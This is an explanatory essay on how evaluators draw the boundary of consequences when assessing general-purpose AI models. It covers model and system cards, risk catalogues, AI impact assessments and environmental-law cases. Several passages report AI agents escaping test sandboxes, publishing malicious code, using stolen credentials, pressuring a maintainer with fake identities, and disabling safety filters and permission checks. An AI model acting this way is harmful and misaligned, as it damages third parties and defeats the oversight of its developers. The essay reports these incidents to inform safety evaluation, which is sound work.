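# Which consequences to assess when evaluating a general-purpose AI model, and when

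## What does it mean to draw a boundary around a model's consequences?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that people can build into many different products. One such model might draft letters, write software, summarise medical papers and operate a web browser. The European Union's AI Act defines the term in much the same way. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can go into many downstream systems. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

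Evaluating a general-purpose AI model means asking what could follow from making it and letting people use it, and those consequences have no natural end. For example, a model might help someone write a spreadsheet that a hospital uses to plan staffing, and the plan might leave a ward short of staff on a difficult night. Nobody would expect the model's developer to have foreseen that shortage. But every evaluator has to stop somewhere, and the assessment boundary separates the consequences they must consider from those they may leave out.

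### From a plan to wide use

Developers make these models in stages, and different harms become possible at each. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries, describes the process well.

Development starts with planning, when the developer decides how large the model will be and collects and cleans the data. Choices made at this stage, before a model exists, already matter for later harm. Researchers have found that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. During pre-training, which comes next, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from the data. The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers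 can run the model.

Further training, which developers call post-training, makes this raw model useful. Staff show it examples of good answers, or reward outputs they like and penalise those they don't. They alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results, and outside organisations may test the model too. After that the company's own staff often use the model, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. The developer then releases the model externally, either by offering access over the internet, which it can monitor and withdraw, or by publishing downloadable weights, which nobody can recall.

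Other companies then build the model into products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. The last stage is wide use, when applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on the same few models, and a fault in one model can appear at once in all the applications built on it.

Here, *training time* means the period from planning a training run until the model is first used for real work or released. *Deployment* means making the model available for use. It is internal when only the developer's staff and systems have access, and external when outsiders do. In practice, these stages overlap, and developers keep retraining models after release.

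### The missing intended use

An engineer evaluating an electric drill starts with the maker's statement that it is for boring holes in wood and masonry, in dry conditions, with an adult holding it. Nearly the whole evaluation follows from that statement. The engineer checks the insulation and how hot the motor gets under load, then considers predictable misuse, such as drilling in the rain. The engineer's job doesn't extend to a burglar drilling out a lock. European law takes a similar approach. The EU's Machinery Regulation refers to risks from "the intended use or any reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a machine, and EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes the test machines must pass to be sold in similar terms.

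Regulators also judge how much harm to accept from a drug by its intended use. A company seeks approval for a particular condition, dose and group of patients. Side effects that would lead a regulator to reject a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer treatment.

Most standards for managing AI risk start with a similar step, before any risks are listed, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes making the intended use explicit as a key part of it. This worked well enough for older AI. If a bank trains a model to flag fraudulent card payments, it is clear what counts as success and why overall accuracy misleads, because a model that never flags anything would be right about nearly every payment. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI test scores measure, makes the general point that good evaluation of such models depended on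 a theory of what the model was meant to do, and that general-purpose models have disrupted this approach.

The AI Act's definitions illustrate the difficulty. The European Commission's text defines "intended purpose" as the use a provider intends for an AI *system*, meaning a finished application, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a departure from that purpose. The definition of a general-purpose *model* mentions only a wide range of tasks, so an evaluator has no stated purpose to start from or to define misuse against. The purpose test comes from product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains, and it is a poor fit for products like ChatGPT.

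Developers publish terms of use, and the European Commission expects them to tell companies that build on the model what its intended tasks are. But an intended task can be as broad as "writes text and code", which rules out almost nothing. Ziosi and colleagues add that the usual division of roles between producer, provider and customer blurs when companies adapt one another's models. They find little guidance on where one company's risk management should end and the next one's begin, which leaves blind spots where the model is built into another company's product.

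### Three choices inside every boundary

Without an intended use to settle the matter, an evaluator has to choose the boundary, and that takes three separate decisions.

Drawing a boundary includes choosing when to assess the model. An evaluator can examine a training plan, a half-trained model, a finished model before release, or the record of a product after a year on the market. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves fewer options. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission holds that once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the developer's duties run from the start of pre-training through later modifications.

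Evaluators must also decide how many other people's decisions to follow the harm through. Lawyers use the term "intervening actor" for someone whose own choice comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. Courts decide whether such a person breaks the chain of causation partly by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm. Evaluators make the same kind of decision, often without saying so. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) state theirs in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They studied what developers report about bias, privacy, energy use and four other matters that a developer can often assess without knowing the application. They left out effects on trust, inequality and employment because those depend on deployment. Bias also depends heavily on context, but they included it, reasoning that skews in the model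 itself are still a useful warning. Laura Weidinger and colleagues make a similar division in their layered framework, which moves from the model to its users to society.

The remaining decision is which kinds and sizes of harm count. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left those four harms to other bodies because the report's purpose had changed, although the harms themselves were the same.

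Size is harder because it requires a number, or at least a rough scale. Ziosi and colleagues cite examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and in British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. No one can confidently calculate comparable figures for a general-purpose model, so developers tend to use the model's abilities as a proxy for risk, or to ask how much risk it adds over a baseline. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, total risk can keep rising while each release appears to add only a little.

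When to assess a model, how far to trace its harms, and how severe a harm must be to count are independent decisions. A company might assess a model very early, trace harms through the actions of any number of criminals, and count only mass deaths. A consumer regulator might assess the same model only after release, trace harms no further than the first product built on it, and count a single unfair loan. Both could call their work a risk assessment.

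### Capability, propensity and effect

Evaluators also differ in what they measure. A *capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. A *propensity* is what the model tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. An *effect* is what happens to somebody as a result. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do.

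The ability to write a convincing scam email is a capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates propensity with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the best allocation, but it keeps producing unfair ones because it has a gender or age bias. A woman losing a promotion as a result would be an effect.

Capability and propensity behave differently enough to need different mathematics. In the standard model from exam design, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

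P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply the odds change. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities don't work like that. Offer a system $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so both too little and too much risk aversion lead to failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues capture this by multiplying two curves, one rising at a lower limit b₁ and one falling at an upper limit b₂:

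P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. Across six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The propensities tested were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, so this is still far from predicting dangerous behaviour.

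A real accident shows the difference between capability, propensity and effect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't. One model, Mythos 5, showed capability by building a malicious software package and publishing it on a public registry. It had written in its reasoning that this would be an attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded, partly from the 2026 date on the machines, that the setting was staged, and it carried on. That is evidence about propensity, though it is harder to interpret because the model's instructions falsely said it had no internet access. The effect was that 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's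 infrastructure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident in late July 2026. In 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting real-world harm. Judged only by its effects, the episode was minor, but that outcome depended on one alert volunteer. The testers had switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do, so the runs are also weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

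### One model, eight harms

We can sort the consequences in one hypothetical case, where eight things go wrong. A company trains a model called Larch, which converses, writes code and operates a computer. The company tests Larch, uses it in its own offices for a month, then sells access to it. A bank builds a loan application on top of Larch.

| | Harm | Earliest stage | Other people's decisions on the way |
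|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Testing | None, apart from any outside testers' |
| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Pre-training | The thief's |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | External release | The user's |
| 4 | A user commits fraud against the terms of use | External release | The user's |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | External release | The user's, to keep talking |
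| 6 | The bank's application makes biased loan decisions | Building into products | The bank's |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | Wide use | Those of thousands of employers |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | Pre-training | None |

Harms 3 to 7 are downstream harms, which reach people through later choices by users, businesses or other AI systems. The table gives the earliest stage at which each harm can usually occur, but an employee with bad intentions could cause harm 3 earlier, during internal use.

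Larch is invented, but most of its harms have real counterparts. Harm 1 has happened to both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models, chiefly one it had never released, broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio and colleagues summarise the evidence for several of the other harms, and it is uneven. Fraud with AI-generated content is well documented, but nobody has systematic figures on how common it is. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Tens of millions of people now use companion apps, and a small minority of them show signs of growing lonelier and socialising less. Early job figures showed no effect on overall employment but some falling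 demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

The harms on the list rank differently by closeness to the developer than by severity. Emissions are the closest, because they occur during training without any outsider having to act, and the company could estimate most of them from its electricity bill. The biological weapon is the most severe, but it requires a criminal to act. A boundary drawn around the closest harms can therefore miss the worst one. Emissions are the only harm on the list that is certain to happen, yet a boundary drawn around catastrophes excludes them.

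If the boundary is too narrow, nobody assesses some harms. The bank assumes that Larch's developer checked for bias, while the developer assumes that bias in lending is the bank's responsibility. Even harms closely tied to the developer's own work can be left out. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although outsiders cannot reliably estimate those costs without the developer's data.

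Too wide a boundary creates a different problem, because the evaluator must report on consequences for which there may be no evidence. Standard tests can miss even effects that arise only slightly beyond the model itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Harm 7 is much further removed from the model. To assess it before release, Larch's developer would have to predict the hiring decisions of thousands of firms, when economists still disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the ones that AI removes.

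## Which harms do model cards and system cards record?

The simplest way to draw an assessment boundary is to let the developer declare one, and model cards do roughly that. A model card is a short public document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format because models came with little or no information about how well they worked and for whom. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. She and others then showed that such systems, which were already in use, made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

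### A boundary by declaration

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to be one or two pages long, with nine sections. The first two cover basic facts about the model and its intended use. The next two cover factors that might change its performance, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photo, and the metrics the developer chose. The card then describes the test data and training data, gives results for each group separately, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats.

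A model card's intended-use section has entries for the main uses, the main users and out-of-scope uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope entry. Its suggested warnings are about technical limits, such as a model being unsuitable for very short texts or working only on black-and-white images.

One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photos. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photos to blind people. Detecting emotions is out of scope because the people who labelled the photos went by physical appearance. The test results, broken down by age and gender, show that the model was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling. That is useful to someone building a photo album. The card's one-line exclusion of emotion detection would also cover an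 employer who wanted to score job applicants' enthusiasm from their interview videos, and the developer has no reason to study what would happen if the employer did so anyway.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation (2022)* describes the ethics section of a model card as the place to record the risks the developer foresaw and what it did to reduce them. Mitchell and colleagues also ask whether anyone *could* use the model for decisions about health or safety, who might be harmed, and how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the developer can't determine the risks, it can state that it considered them and that they remain unknown.

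A card also comes late in the process. Mitchell and colleagues intended it to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. The card therefore helps people choose among models that someone else has already judged fit to release.

### When the intended use is almost anything

Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they liked. Their example of a general task was recognising plants worldwide, as opposed to those in the Pacific Northwest. A more recent template, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), has a field for whether the developer built the model for specific tasks or as a "general-purpose tool", and a developer can complete it with "general-purpose tool" alone.

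Such a broad answer about intended use also weakens other parts of the card, because the developer is supposed to choose the metrics and the groups to compare based on that use. In a surveillance system, for example, the operators want few missed matches, while the people being watched want few false ones, so nobody can say which error matters more without knowing the use. The same mistake by Larch, the invented model from the first section, could spoil a poem or lead to a wrong loan decision.

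The out-of-scope entry also changes meaning. In the original examples, it covered uses for which a model would work badly. The 2026 template adds potential misuse, such as writing scam emails, which Larch may do very well. A buyer who learns that a model can't handle colour images has a practical reason not to use it for them, but a fraudster has no such reason to avoid using Larch for scams.

### From model cards to system cards

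The leading developers now publish much longer documents, which they call system cards. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, it credited model cards as an inspiration. The name refers to the whole system because what people can get out of a model depends on the filters and tools around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a single set of weights in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these filters for vetted users, a difference that a card about the weights alone would leave out.

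The document is more than 200 pages long but has no heading for intended use. A short passage links to the company's Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses and sets rules for high-risk uses.

Anthropic tested for a wide range of harms:

- Chemical and biological weapons, where it compared the model with the capability thresholds in its own safety policy. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one.
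- Automated AI research, and hacking.
- Harmful requests, child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, social bias and election integrity.
- Malicious use of agents, including influence campaigns, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.
- The model's own conduct, such as deceiving users or evading monitors.
- The welfare of the model itself, which has no counterpart in the 2019 format.

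The introduction mentions a few other concerns, but the card reports no tests of them. Anthropic describes its standards for treating the crowd workers who help train its models, and says that it respects website owners' instructions when collecting training data. No heading in the card covers energy use, employment, copyright, users' privacy or theft of the weights. Fraud has no heading either, though the harmful-request tests draw on areas in the Usage Policy. These gaps can't all exist because the harms are hard to measure, since energy use is easy to measure.

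Other recent cards have a similar structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, also covers prompt injection, mental health and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Both it and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have a section on internal deployment. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through its card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), under headings that follow much the same order as the September card.

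### What the timing of the tests allows

Anthropic evaluated the model before release, using the final version unless it notes otherwise. Some of the evidence is from earlier, including training records that the company reviewed for signs of cheating and its monitoring of the model during internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks disabled. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it.

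The last round of outside testing can be very short. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to the model on 26 October and OpenAI released it on 17 November. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. Three weeks was long enough to fix the refusals, but would hardly have been long enough to repeat pre-training if the testers had found that the model should never have learned the material.

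Tests before release also measure capabilities and propensities, but they reveal very little about effects. For example, in Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Developers can revise a card later, and OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card within a week. One addition was a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

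### Nearly half a million cards

Most developers have no safety team and write far less. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded information on 765,973 model repositories from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2024. Of these, 461,181 had cards. The researchers found sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias, misuse and out-of-scope uses in 64,116 of the cards, or 14%.

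Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 52,983 had only the default template, which asks for details of the risks, and others only pointed to another card. That left 9,668 cards that described any actual risk, about 2% of the total. Only 2,672 of the 64,116 sections were unique. Rao and colleagues compared this with an October 2022 snapshot, in which about 17% of cards had a risk section, so the share with a risk section had fallen as the number of cards grew. They suspect that people who adapt an existing model often reuse its card.

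The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to turn each passage into short statements of what could go wrong. Its output matched human annotations 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The extraction produced 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers removed duplicates with software and then by hand, leaving a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories, and its labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

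Many entries are vague, such as "makes mistakes". Others are very specific, like a warning about bias towards female anime characters. Some advise against relying on a model for legal advice or urgent medical decisions. (Anthropic's card, by contrast, has scores for legal and medical work in its capabilities section.)

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly by researchers. The AI Incident Database, compiled from news reports, had 869 incidents by January 2025. The table's first row combines two of the study's categories, and the researchers' figure in that row is the total minus the other five categories.

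| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

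Leaving aside the first row, malicious use shows the largest gap between what developers report and what incidents show. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest developer statement the researchers cite is an accurate note that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which wouldn't help anyone prevent a scam.

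The comparison can't establish that this is a blind spot, as Rao and colleagues call it, though they may be right. The figures are shares of a total, so a developer who writes ten lines about bias and one about fraud appears to neglect fraud, despite having foreseen it. That one line can also cover any number of scams, which the incident database counts separately. Finally, the comparison uses all 37,401 mentions, around 13 for every distinct risk, so a paragraph that developers paste into a thousand cards counts a thousand times.

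The study also didn't match models with incidents. One of the recorded system failures was a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, which no one would expect a language model's card to cover. A proper test of foresight would compare a particular model's card, written before release, with what that model later led to. Rao and colleagues also point out that social and economic harms develop slowly and seldom make news as a single event, so their small share of incidents doesn't show that researchers worry too much about them.

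The study does give good evidence of what a reader can learn from the cards. Someone choosing a model on Hugging Face in 2024 would usually have found nothing about risk in its card. When developers did mention risks, they mostly described faults in the model's output and rarely discussed what other people might do with the model.

### Does an out-of-scope label reduce harm?

One complaint about out-of-scope labels is that they shift responsibility from the developer to the user without making the harm less likely. This could happen under a proposal in *Building Trust* (2024), a paper on AI security and safety, to give each card a "scope" entry for known problems that the producer cannot or will not fix. The paper's example is a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. The entry warns people that the producer won't deal with reports of such attacks,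 but the attacks still work.

People harmed by a model may never see its model card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that this kind of documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. For example, someone refused a loan is unlikely to look up the model card for the model their bank used.

The reply is that users can't choose well without the label, and *Building Trust* defends its scope entry on the same ground. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card, for a model that scores comments for toxicity, shows how a label can help. The card advises against fully automated moderation, and its results show that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that a later version did much better. Website operators who read this card can use the later version and keep a human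 moderator, so fewer people will have harmless comments removed.

The reply is convincing for users who want to avoid the harm and can act on the warning. Larch's bank is probably one of them, but a fraudster isn't. Even the bank needs more than a disclaimer like "Not tested for lending", which leaves it to do all the testing itself. Error rates for different groups on a lending task would give it somewhere to start. The bank also has to trust whoever wrote the card. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's reliability depends on its creator's honesty, and they recommend outside audits alongside it.

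### The eight harms in a system card

If Larch's developer published a card with the same coverage as Anthropic's, it would record the eight harms as follows.

| | Harm | Would the card record it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Yes, if the developer noticed before publication |
| 2 | Someone steals the weights | No |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Yes, at length |
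| 4 | A user commits fraud | Partly, through tests of harmful requests |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | Partly, through tests on self-harm and disordered eating |
| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | Partly, through general tests of bias |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | No |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | No |

Harm 1 has already influenced a card. In the September document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

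The original format would have handled only harm 6 better. If the bank had bought a model built only to assess loans, a card on the 2019 pattern would have listed lending as the intended use and given error rates by age, sex and race where the data allowed. Larch's card would have much more about biological weapons, and the bank would have to work out the error rates for lending itself.

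## How far do impact assessments follow a chain of effects?

Governments use impact assessments for the work that Larch's system card left to the bank. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a planned system could harm before putting it to use. The idea comes largely from environmental law, where judges have argued for decades about how far along a chain of effects an assessor must look.

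### Assessments that begin with a use

Canada's federal government has a detailed impact assessment for automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any software that a department uses to make an administrative decision about someone, or a related assessment. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, to check that the answers still match what the department built. They then publish the result.

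The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The impacts it covers include effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. How long these effects last and whether they can be reversed also matter. Earning at least 80% of the points for precautions lowers the risk score by 15%. For example, a system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, falls in Level III of four, "high impact". If the department also earns 62 points for precautions, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. Some requirements are lighter at that level, including those on peer review and human involvement.

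*Article 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act places a similar duty on some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk system, and to firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. The assessment covers effects on fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and privacy.

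Larch's bank would have to complete one of these assessments, but not yet. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. On CMS's reading, suppliers need no assessment to keep selling a system that was already on the market by then, as long as its design stays the same.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is voluntary and broader. It offers guidance to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses an AI system, and the organisation chooses at which stages of the system's life to assess it. The assessment covers impacts on individuals, groups and society as a whole, and considers foreseeable applications as well as intended ones. But the assessor still starts with a particular system and a list of things people might do with it.

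Larch's developer would struggle to fill in any of these forms after pre-training. The Canadian form requires officials to describe the decision that the system will make or support, and the people subject to it. The government tells officials to pick the lowest-scoring option if an answer is unknown, so a developer could get a low score simply because it didn't know who would use its model or for what. The directive also excludes systems in test environments, so nobody would have to assess the first harm on our list, a test agent damaging a stranger's computers.

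The scoring rule illustrates a problem that Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues described in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that the people who design an assessment partly create the impacts that it measures. An impact is a stand-in that an institution has agreed to count, and it can come to differ from the harm that people actually suffer. In Canada's scoring, the questions about data carry up to 55 points and the questions about the system's effects carry up to 52. The same problem may soon arise in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for Article 27, and busy deployers will probably look for few harms beyond those the questionnaire mentions.

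Someone wrongly refused a loan has been harmed even if the assessment doesn't cover that harm. But somebody chooses which harms to count, and that person often has a stake in the result. In environmental law, the losing side can challenge the choice in court.

### What counts as an effect of a project

The main American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. British planning law has a similar requirement, which implements an EU directive. Both requirements are procedural, so an authority that has properly studied the damage can still approve the project. Lawsuits under these laws are therefore about what officials must know when they decide.

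*After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) discusses American rules from 1978 that required agencies to consider three kinds of effect. Direct effects happen at the time and place of the project, like the felling of trees to make way for a road. Indirect effects happen later or further away but are still reasonably foreseeable, like the building of warehouses around a new junction. Cumulative effects are what a project adds to the effects of other projects, whoever runs them. For example, a car park draining into a river may do little by itself, but may cause a flood if nineteen others already drain there. The Trump administration withdrew the government-wide rules in 2025, leaving agencies with the statute, the case law and their own procedures.

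Splitting a project into parts and assessing each one separately can make it look harmless. A state that wants a 30-mile road through a forest, for example, could seek approval for six five-mile stretches, each with a modest effect. American courts call this segmentation and forbid it. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites federal highway rules that require each stretch to have logical end points, be useful by itself, and leave the alternatives open. The last condition matters because nobody will seriously consider a different route for the sixth stretch once the other five exist. An AI developer could do something similar by releasing frequent updates to a model and assessing each one only against the previous version.

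Tiering is the legitimate way to divide an assessment. An agency first studies a whole programme in broad terms, such as offering a region of seabed for oil drilling. It then writes a narrower assessment for each proposed well, referring to the broad one for anything already covered. This lets officials study each question when they have the information to answer it. Tiering goes wrong when each group of assessors leaves a problem to the other, as Larch's developer and the bank might do with bias.

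Article 27 allows a simple form of tiering, because a deployer can rely on an impact assessment the system's provider has already done. That would help Larch's bank only if someone further up the chain had looked at lending.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

Companies extract a waxy crude oil in Utah's Uinta Basin. A railroad and a coalition of seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile line to connect the basin to the national rail network, so that the oil could reach Gulf Coast refineries. They needed permission from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator. The Board finished its environmental study in August 2021 and approved the line several months later.

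Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the approval, arguing, among other things, that the Board had not analysed the effects of the extra drilling at one end of the journey or the refining at the other. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed. It reasoned that the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production, and that the Board could reject the railway if the environmental harm outweighed the transport benefits. It concluded that the Board could therefore prevent those effects and should have studied them.

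The US Supreme Court reversed this in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and five agreed on the main opinion, written by Justice Kavanaugh. The Court held that an agency must study the effects of the project in front of it, but need not study other projects separate in time or place. The Board had no authority over oil wells or refineries, and other people would decide whether to build them. Kavanaugh accepted that their effects might be foreseeable, but held that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". In accident law, that chain is broken when a harm is too remote to blame on someone.

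An effect may fall within the boundary even if it occurs far away. Kavanaugh's examples include polluted water that harms fish many miles downstream and fumes that drift predictably into another area. He also wrote that courts should defer to agencies about where to set the boundary, so an agency can study more than the minimum.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. In her view, an agency has to consider an effect only if it could act on what it learned. A railway of this kind is a common carrier, which means it can't choose its freight, and the Board couldn't reject one because of harm done by the products it carried. Studying that harm would therefore have been pointless. If an agency could act, Sotomayor would then ask whether it had been reasonable to treat the effect as too remote.

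The majority's main practical concern was delay. Kavanaugh complained that project opponents, who don't always care much about the environment, had used NEPA to slow construction. Kranz and Perls reply that serious delays under the statute are rare and often result from understaffed agencies and inconsistent standards. The outcome was unsurprising. According to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, *Seven County* was the Supreme Court's eighteenth NEPA case, and environmental plaintiffs have lost every one.

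*Seven County* has already changed results in lower courts. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit required the federal regulator of gas pipelines to estimate the emissions from burning the gas that a pipeline would deliver. In September 2025 the same court held that *Seven County* had ended that requirement, and rejected a challenge to the approval of the Cumberland pipeline. Paterson cites a similar ruling from August 2025 and two decisions in which the regulator relied on *Seven County*. He argues that judges now ask what an agency regulates instead of what it can foresee, and that agencies can now split up a project's effects by jurisdiction even where they aren't allowed to split up the project.

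### An oil well and the fuel it would produce

A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A company wanted to produce oil from six wells over 20 years at Horse Hill in Surrey, a project large enough to need an environmental assessment. The company argued that the assessment should cover only the greenhouse gases released within the site's boundary. The council agreed and gave permission without considering the emissions from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local resident, asked the courts to overturn the decision.

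Each court that heard the case drew the boundary differently. The High Court held that emissions from burning the oil fell outside the assessment as a matter of law. A majority of the Court of Appeal left it to each council to judge whether the link between extracting oil and burning it was close enough. All five Supreme Court justices rejected that approach because two councils could then give opposite answers to the same question and both be right.

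Finch won by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, relied on facts that both sides accepted. If the project went ahead, people would inevitably burn the oil, and there was an established method for estimating the emissions. The council had produced an estimate for the case. On those facts, the majority held, the emissions were plainly effects of the project. They counted even though the burning would happen elsewhere, since indirect effects often occur away from a project. Refining the oil didn't break the chain either, because it doesn't change the oil's basic nature or intended use.

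The High Court judge had worried that if an oil company must count the emissions from burning its oil, a steelworks would have to count the emissions from every car and aircraft containing its steel. The majority thought this did not follow. An assessor does not have to guess what will happen to oil, but steel has many possible uses, and an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate of the eventual emissions is possible.

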